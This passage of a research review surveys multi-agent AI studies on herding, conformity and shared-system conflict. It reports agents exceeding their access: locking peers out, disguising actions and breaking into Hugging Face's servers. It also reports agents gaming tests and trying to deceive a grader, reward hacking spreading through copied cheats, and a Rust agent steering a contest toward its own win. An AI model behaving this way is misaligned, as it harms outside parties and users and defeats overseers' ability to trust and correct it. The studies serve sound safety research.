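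In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. They generated 48 new songs so that none would be in the models' training data. Each agent received a short profile with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. The next agent then took its turn.

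For each model, the researchers compared three conditions:

| Condition | What agents saw | Worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Titles in random order, no counts | 1 with 1,440 agents |
| Weak influence | Titles in random order, with the number of recommendations so far | 8 with 720 agents each |
| Strong influence | The same numbers, with the most recommended titles first | 8 with 720 agents each |

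The independent world shows how much a model likes each song when it has only the song to judge. To measure how far an influence world strays from this, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) log[*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)],

where *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of all recommendations in the influence world and *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world. (They first added half a recommendation to every song's count, because a share of zero would make the measure break down.) Their second measure, *unpredictability*, compares the influence worlds with one another. It is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs.

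Suppose there are only two songs, and each gets half of the recommendations in the independent world. If the first song gets 90 per cent in every influence world, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms, but unpredictability is zero because the same song always wins. If the first song gets 90 per cent in half of the influence worlds and the second gets 90 per cent in the other half, the divergence is the same but unpredictability is high.

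Both measures rose in all 13 models when agents saw the counts. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as the people in Music Lab under weak influence, and four times as far under strong influence. Models that don't reason step by step before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as those that do under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence, and were nearly twice as unpredictable. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model tested, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Three reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

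Hashemi and colleagues also tested what best predicted a song's success. The table gives correlations, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Population | Song's appeal, weak influence | First 30 agents, weak influence | Song's appeal, strong influence | First 30 agents, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

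For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices matched those of later agents almost perfectly (0.998), while the songs' appeal hardly mattered (0.118). The high figures for reasoning models are weaker evidence of herding. Agents running on the same model have similar tastes, so the first 30 may predict the rest partly because they all like the same songs. Among reasoning models, a song's success followed its appeal as closely as it did among people, and more closely under strong influence.

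### Cascades that correct themselves

An early mistake does less harm if later agents correct it. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the ranking in the independent world. Among people, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

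The lack of correction is more worrying for models whose populations moved far from their independent ranking, because they remain wrong by their own standard. Populations that stayed close to that ranking had little to correct. The experiment ended after 720 agents, and a longer one might have shown some recovery.

The comparison with people is approximate. People listened to the songs, while agents read the lyrics. People downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked. In one of the two human experiments, the songs appeared in a grid rather than a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore say that attributing the gap to the difference between people and models would require a matched experiment with people. But people strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, and most models did not. Part of the human response to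 strong influence may therefore have been a response to position, in which case the comparison understates how much more the models herd.

Making the models' choices less random did not help. Letting each agent read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four lowered the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell only slightly. Reading more lyrics gives good songs a better chance of being noticed, but the counts still influence which ones an agent recommends.

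### Two tests that call for opposite remedies

Anthropic ran two tests that show why the obvious remedy for herding, making agents trust their own judgement more, could backfire. In the first, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62 per cent.

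The second test used a *hidden profile*, a kind of task that psychologists designed for human groups. Four agents discussed two options and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were scattered among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups running on other Claude models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

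An agent does badly on the first test if it believes too much, and on the second if it gives too little weight to a lone dissenter from an apparent consensus. Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one failure but worsen the other.

### What firmness costs

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured this trade-off in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They asked 23 open models questions from MMLU (a broad range of school and university subjects), GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (isolated facts). Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading that four other AI assistants agreed on a different answer. When the four were wrong, the models abandoned 22.8 per cent of their correct answers on MMLU, 54.8 per cent on GPQA and 71.0 per cent on SimpleQA. In 84 to 89 per cent of these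 cases, they switched to the answer the four had given.

*Resistance* is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when the others are unanimously wrong. *Receptivity* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the others are unanimously right. On MMLU, the average model started with a resistance of 74.9 per cent and a receptivity of 59.6 per cent. The table shows how six changes to the prompt affected each measure, in percentage points.

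| Change to the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four gives a third answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| "Focus only on the question itself" | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| "You are a confident, independent expert" | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reconsider the question before answering | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Switch only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Work through the question step by step | +2.6 | +2.2 |

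The first five prompts each made models better at resisting a wrong group but less willing to accept correction from a right one. Asking a model to reconsider saves 79 correct answers per thousand cases in which the model is right and the group is wrong, but loses 153 corrections per thousand cases in which the model is wrong and the group is right. It therefore improves accuracy overall only where the first situation is at least about twice as common as the second. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the fifth prompt themselves to improve both measures, but it also failed. A prompt can tell a model to favour its own answer, but it doesn't give the model a new way to find out who is right.

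Step-by-step reasoning sometimes improves both resistance and receptivity. On the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It did not reliably change either on subjects that depend on remembering facts. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning raised resistance but lowered receptivity. The researchers divided the MMLU subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens the result, although someone who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

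The other four assistants were scripted, and each condition used only one prompt, so a live discussion might turn out differently. But the result bears on existing advice to operators, because the table includes versions of a devil's advocate, a distilled context and reflection, which Reid and colleagues recommend as prompt-level protections against false consensus. An operator who measured only how often agents follow a wrong majority would conclude that all three work.

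*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) appears to show that peers do more harm than good, but its baseline exaggerates the difference. Six wrong peers raised the rate at which four small models abandoned correct answers from 15.6 to 62.9 per cent, while six correct peers raised the rate at which the models fixed wrong answers from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent. The starting figures come from groups in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Such a group already favours the right answer, so the benefit of correct peers looks smaller and the harm from wrong ones looks larger. On MMLU, Hussain and Nielbo found that correct peers had the larger effect, fixing 59.6 per cent of wrong answers, while wrong peers spoiled 22.8 per cent of right ones.

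### Whether better models conform less

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models follow the majority less. In the music experiment, divergence fell as models' scores on a general ability index rose. Hussain and Nielbo found that models with higher accuracy on MMLU conformed less often, and that size made no difference. But De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more, and that this effect was strong in one of three families.

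The tasks may explain the difference. When a model can check an answer or judge a lyric for itself, a better model has stronger grounds for disagreeing with the majority, and the reasoning models had time to do this. A bare list of opinions leaves nothing to check, and a capable model may just take in the list more accurately. Across the 23 models, the more accurate ones also tended to be less receptive, so part of what looks like better judgement may be a general resistance to changing answers. Mythos 5 is a counterexample. It did best in both of Anthropic's tests, which compared only Claude models but show that a model can improve on both measures at once.

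### Changing the discussion instead of the agents

Operators can also change what agents see and when. Reid and colleagues suggest *blind voting*, in which agents give a first answer before they see anyone else's. In the two-library example, this would prevent the cascade because every test result would count. Blind voting would not solve a hidden profile, where each agent's own information points the wrong way.

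Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, looked for the cause of failure in such tasks. In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that East Town has shelter and volunteers, that West City has hotels with supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Each of these four facts means little alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

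Across 65 such tasks, groups running on 15 models chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. The agents could use the missing facts once another agent stated them. On 18 of the tasks, making every agent disclose everything at the start raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent. This partly undermines the picture of a single dial, because the groups failed when agents seldom shared facts that only they held, not when the others distrusted those facts. The agents didn't know that the others lacked their information.

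Adding a dissenter gave less consistent results. On three tasks, telling one of the four agents to disagree raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23 to 49 per cent but cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89 to 31 per cent. Three tasks is a small sample, and on the larger set of 18 the same Gemini model scored only 17 per cent without a dissenter. A short procedure worked better. In each of two rounds, every agent stated one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. After both rounds, each agent summed up the evidence and voted. Accuracy rose from 4 to 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

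All the agents in these discussions were honest. A procedure that hears every agent will also hear any that lie, so the agents still have to decide whom to believe, and current models partly rely on irrelevant cues. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) told 12 open models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and showed them a unanimous wrong answer. The models adopted it 16.4 per cent of the time when it came from other members of Group Blue, 4.2 per cent when it came from Group Green, and 13.3 per cent when there were no labels. The labels were meaningless, but an attacker could use one to gain trust. Asking the models to reason step by step halved conformity when there were no labels and removed most of the difference between the groups.

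Anthropic points out that people do not rely on individual judgement alone to solve this problem. People who lie risk their reputations, and courts discount the testimony of interested parties and protect lone witnesses. Agents mostly lack such institutions. Qu and colleagues advise designers to verify peers' answers instead of counting them. Hussain and Nielbo have not yet tested outside tools, but they expect that a search or calculation by one would raise both resistance and receptivity, because the result does not depend on what the group believes.

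## AI agents with separate tasks on a shared system

The agents in the herding experiments all faced the same question. Agents used for work more often have separate tasks and affect one another only because they share a computer, codebase or calendar. Anthropic's study of price-setting and trust also gave groups of Claude agents this kind of work, and three of its experiments went wrong in different ways.

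### A flooded queue

In the first, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Suppose ten agents each send one request a minute, and the system fills its slots by picking at random from the requests it receives. Each agent gets a tenth of the slots. If one agent starts sending 30 requests a second, it sends 1,800 of the 1,809 requests that arrive each minute and gets 99.5 per cent of the slots. The other nine get almost nothing until they do the same. Once they have, each agent is back to a tenth, but the system has to handle 18,000 requests a minute instead of ten. An agent that slowed down alone would lose most of its share, so it is a Nash equilibrium for all ten to send 30 requests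 a second, provided that sending requests has no drawback for an agent and none can send them any faster.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but adds that this depends on their prompts and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Such an agreement would also be fragile, because if nine agents kept to one request a minute, the tenth could still take nearly every slot. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, recommends building quotas and waiting times into the system. The owner of a queue can count requests and refuse the excess without needing the agents to agree, but a quota per agent fails if agents can open extra accounts.

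### Thirty agents and one name

Anthropic blames the flood partly on how similar the agents were. Agents with the same model and similar prompts and tools tend to act alike even when they have many options. In an early version of another experiment, 30 agents started work at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

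When agents make the same choice, the result may be only a nuisance, such as a duplicate branch name. It becomes dangerous when the choice is a mistake, because the agents then fail together, which is called correlated failure. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10 per cent chance of making a certain bad decision. On average three will make it, however alike they are. If they decide independently, all 30 will almost never make it together, but if they always decide alike, all 30 will make it one time in ten.

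Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. If each agent errs with probability *p*, and the errors of any two agents have correlation *ρ*, the share of *n* agents that err has the variance

*p*(1 − *p*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

The square root of this, the standard deviation, measures how far the share typically is from its average of 10 per cent. For independent agents, it is 5.5 percentage points with 30 agents and 0.5 points with 3,000. When *ρ* = 0.5, it is 22 points with 30 agents and still 21 with 3,000. Larger populations made the naming game more predictable, but they give little protection against errors that agents share. An operator can't work out *ρ* from one agent's error rate alone, but could estimate it by giving the same cases to many copies and checking whether they fail on the same ones.

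Anthropic expects more variety among agents in the wider world, since their contexts will differ and they presumably won't all be Claude models.

### Up to 80 agents building a game

In the second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each group had a forum and a shared code repository, and each agent worked on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. To change the game, an agent opened a *pull request*, a proposed change that takes effect when someone merges it into the main version.

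The share of pull requests that agents merged fell as the groups grew, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Conflicts become more likely in a larger group because any two agents may edit the same code, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten agents to 3,160 with 80.

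Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping out of one another's files. Anthropic measured this with a *code sharing* score. For each file an agent worked on, the score takes the proportion that other agents wrote. It then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote more of the code. An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. Only Sonnet 5 agents had both a relatively high score and a high rate of merging.

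All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. It made little difference whether the prompt let agents form their own teams, prescribed teams such as programmers and play-testers, or named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the chief executive had no real authority because it could not cancel work or control a budget.

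That can't be the whole explanation, because a lead with little authority beyond the title has also managed a far larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. Agents claimed tasks in a shared database, and a program checked each proof. The task probably mattered more than the hierarchy. A correct proof of one statement doesn't invalidate the proof of another, but a change to one part of a game can break the rest, and no program can check whether a game is fun.

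Sharing a machine had also caused trouble for the proof team. With about 100 agents on one computer, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The developers solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

Agents in Anthropic's study also succeeded at work that divides easily. A group of 45 agents with a forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while agents working separately in assigned search areas found 21. The group used about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the areas that the separate agents searched. Within those areas, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per unit of text.

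### How a turf war starts

In the third experiment, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same Python server program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Nobody told the agents about one another. Each worked from its own virtual machine and had broad permissions on a fourth, where the program ran. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

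With every model, the agents quickly assumed, at first wrongly, that the others were obstructing them on purpose. When one agent installs its Rust version, as its task requires, it displaces the Go version. The Go agent finds its work gone, restores it and tries to protect it, which displaces the Rust version. The Rust agent interprets this as hostility and acts against the Go agent. By then the suspicion is correct, because the agents are working against one another. They cut off one another's access, shut down one another's programs and disguised what they were doing, and their methods became more aggressive over time.

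An agent can find reasons for each step it takes. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out. It noted that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable.

Agents can escalate a conflict even if each responds with less interference than it suffered. Suppose every hostile act hits all the other agents, and each agent responds with *r* times the total interference it has just suffered. With two agents, interference changes by a factor *g* = *r* in each round, so at *r* = 0.6 the conflict dies out. With three agents, each suffers from two others, so *g* = 2*r* = 1.2, and interference grows about sixfold in ten rounds. With *n* agents, the factor is (*n* − 1)*r*. A developer who tested these hypothetical agents only in pairs would therefore miss the escalation.

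### Ending by force, passivity or truce

Anthropic counted a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, with dozens unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs, and Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share.

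Agents could reach truces when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. In many of these runs, they apologised in written notes, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because runs counted as truces even when one agent first ended the conflict by force and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce. This happened in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

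A truce can also fail the users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest between the three versions and keep the one that performed best. In one of these runs, the Rust agent proposed a contest it expected to win, and its reasoning included a reminder not to look as if it was choosing favourable measures. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set. The users had no say, though one of them might have needed Go for reasons other than speed.

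The commentary notes that the researchers themselves assigned the contradictory tasks and granted the broad rights, and that the two rarely occur together in normal use. The experiment therefore shows how such conflicts can develop but not how common they are. Anthropic says behaviour it observed in real deployment inspired the test, but doesn't describe the case. Narrower rights would have prevented the lockouts, but agents allowed to install their own versions could still have kept replacing one another's.

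### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Conflicts between users are usually milder than this, and a compromise would often serve everyone fairly well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied such conflicts in four simulated environments. It compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves all the users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. In most teams the agents could message each other, but in "silent" teams they could not.

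In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs. In one scenario, four users have 92 jobs that would take 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. In the second environment, four users each want a software fix merged before a release deadline, but there isn't enough testing capacity for all four. In the third, agents must fit urgent patients into a fully booked clinic by moving routine appointments. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user has a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

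The table shows how close the groups came to the best possible result. For the clinic, it instead shows how often they booked the urgent patient in time and also rebooked the displaced one. The first figure in each cell is for Claude Opus 5 and the second is for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Environment | Team with messages | Coordinator | Changes that helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% | A lead who ranks jobs by value |
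| Software release | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% | A clear order of priority |
| Clinic | 71%, 65% | 84%, 74% | Stricter booking instructions |
| Group meal or trip | Honours the request about half as often as the coordinator | – | No ordering before reading all messages |

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

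Agents with separate tasks failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, larger teams were more passive. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16, or fewer than two agents per team on average. Teams also spent tokens on jobs that never finished. In the clinic, direct messages sometimes lowered the success rate. In the runs that allow a comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 per cent of the time without direct messages and 69.5 per cent with them, probably because shared patient notes already contained much of what agents needed to know.

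Timing was a large part of the problem with group meals and trips. In at least 94 per cent of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed it. But the request was in that agent's context by the time it placed the order or booking in only 47 to 67 per cent of these runs. In most runs, at least one agent also made a change that went against the request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs.

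### A lead helps some teams and hurts others

Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the computing-budget teams at every size. The lead helped whether it had sole power to change jobs or could only advise, which is further evidence that a lead does not always need exclusive powers. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers told the lead to put tokens where they would do the most good and the coordinator to do its best for everyone.

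In the hardest software-release scenario, adding a lead that had no guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's result from 65 to 38 per cent of the best plan, and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55 to 44 per cent. Telling every agent the release manager's priorities raised Opus 5 to 97 per cent without any lead. Sonnet 5 reached 95 per cent when its agents were also told to drop the last item. These last two figures come from about five runs each.

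For group meals and trips, the researchers reran cases that had failed. Agents using Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5 per cent of plain reruns, and those using Sonnet 5 did so in 30.3 per cent. Allowing only a lead to place the order made hardly any difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figures to 73.1 and 62.3 per cent. House rules against overriding others or ordering early had helped less than blocking did, and overrides continued.

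In the clinic, better instructions alone raised success above the coordinators' rates, which were achieved without these instructions. Agents had often known that a patient needed urgent care but still offered a later date or suggested the emergency department. After the researchers told them to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.

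An operator therefore has to know why a team is failing before choosing a remedy. Most of these remedies also require someone with the authority over the shared system to appoint a lead, set priorities or block an order. Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be no such person where agents from different owners happen to meet. A single coordinator has a similar limitation, since all users must trust it with their requests.

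### Mixing models

Running agents on different models makes it less likely that they all fail at once, but can make partial failures more common. Suppose that all agents on one model make the same bad decision 10 per cent of the time, and an operator splits the group evenly between two such models whose errors are unrelated. The chance that every agent fails at once drops from 10 to 1 per cent, but the chance that at least half of the group fails rises from 10 to 19 per cent. The benefit is smaller if both models were trained on similar data and share some of their errors.

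Different models can also have incompatible habits, as in the naming game, where the mixed group never agreed on a word. In the computing budget experiment, teams of GPT agents and teams of Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Paliskara and colleagues report results only for teams of a single model, so we can only guess what would happen in a mixed team, but users whose agents leave other people's jobs alone could well lose out to users whose agents interfere.

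Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. If operators select models by the group's score, or users switch to whichever agent finishes its jobs, models that interfere could displace those that ask first.

### Whether better models cooperate better

These failures may not be permanent, since newer models did better in several of the experiments. They merged more of their code and settled their conflicts sooner, and Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce. Mythos 5 also did best in Anthropic's two tests of trust.

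But Anthropic warns that a model's cooperativeness is separate from its other capabilities, and that a more capable model may take forceful action sooner. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before finding a peaceful solution. Sonnet 5 reached more truces than Mythos Preview, and it was the only model in the game experiment that both shared code and merged most of its changes.

Results from the clinic were similar, with models from several companies. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol was the best coordinator, with a success rate of 92.6 per cent, but its teams succeeded only 56.9 per cent of the time. Opus 5 was a weaker coordinator, at 84.6 per cent, but had the best teams, at 70.2 per cent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the GPT-5.6-sol teams reached 92.8 per cent, so their difficulty was in handling scattered information,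 not in the booking itself.

Developers therefore have to test cooperation directly. Paliskara and colleagues have turned three of their environments into MAMUBench, a benchmark with 74 scenarios. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and they say most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments.

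## Behaviour that spreads between deployed agents

In the turf-war experiment, agents affected one another because researchers had put them on the same server. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another during a test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Some cited the others' actions as a reason to continue. A later OpenAI page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, calls the incident the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models.

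### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the problem began in training in May, when agents that should have worked in isolation started leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system and found a way onto the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May. But when the system had an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know that agents were using it to exchange messages. They rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and the company restarted its tests.

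In one of these tests, ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety.

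The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test, and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They put much of their joint effort into trying to deceive this grader, and hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early the next day, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The agents had gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they got their flags.

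### What the agents wrote about their peers

One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

Wijk and colleagues also followed 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share taking part rose quickly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent once an agent had confirmed a way in. An AI sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or dividing up the work, and 21 as trying to help their peers. The investigators did not have time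 to check these classifications in detail.

A few agents refused to join. One proposed emailing the owner of a data set and dropped the idea when another agent objected. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

### Influence or selection

The agents on the board were not a random sample, so contagion may not fully explain the jump from 20 to 90 per cent. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there came from a set of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat on such a task. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that these agents may have been easy to influence because their peers' conduct justified something they were already doing.

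Some of the behaviour arose without copying. After the July rebuild erased all the old messages, agents set up one message board, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of the first board, set up a second, which became the popular one. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, so they may have reacted the same way to the same obstacle. OpenAI believes that training agents to work in teams taught them to look for others even when they were supposed to work alone.

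Selection explains which agents met on the board better than it explains why they attacked an outside company. What changed for them on 11 July was that other agents were attacking and had shared a method that worked. The method alone could have drawn in an agent that wasn't influenced by what its peers did. If so, the board made agents more capable of harm but not more willing to do it.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If agents follow bad examples, developers can train them to distrust those examples. If agents lack only the means to misbehave, isolating them matters more. If each agent is reacting separately to the same frustration, agents need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is working on all three remedies, including rewards for agents that identify a broken task and stop.

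The incident is poor evidence of how often ordinary deployed agents would behave this way, because OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring it used elsewhere, and the main model was never meant for release. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT models could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm over a day before the break-in. Such behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5, under test by the UK AI Security Institute, used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

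Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. A bigger weakness is that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the grader.

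### Choosing who sees a bad example

An experimenter can separate influence from selection by deciding which agents see a peer cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this with programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

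Working alone, 7 per cent of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Most of this rise came from the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave single agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Someone who simply compared lone agents with teams would have attributed the effect of the instructions to the group.

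Teammates did matter once there was something to copy. Vaid planted cheats in the record and labelled them as accepted:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These agents had the same model and instructions in every column, so selection cannot explain the differences. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

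The accepted cheat could have influenced other agents by showing them that cheating was allowed or by showing them how to do it. Vaid found signs of both. When the record contained neither a label nor the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's code, so approval was not necessary. But adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent, even though the agents saw the same code.

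Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave agents a peer's account of cheating but no code to copy. They formed 420 teams of three agents, each with a different impossible coding task, and told every agent it had already failed three times. A fourth teammate, controlled by the researchers, either said it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did this, said it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent.

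| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
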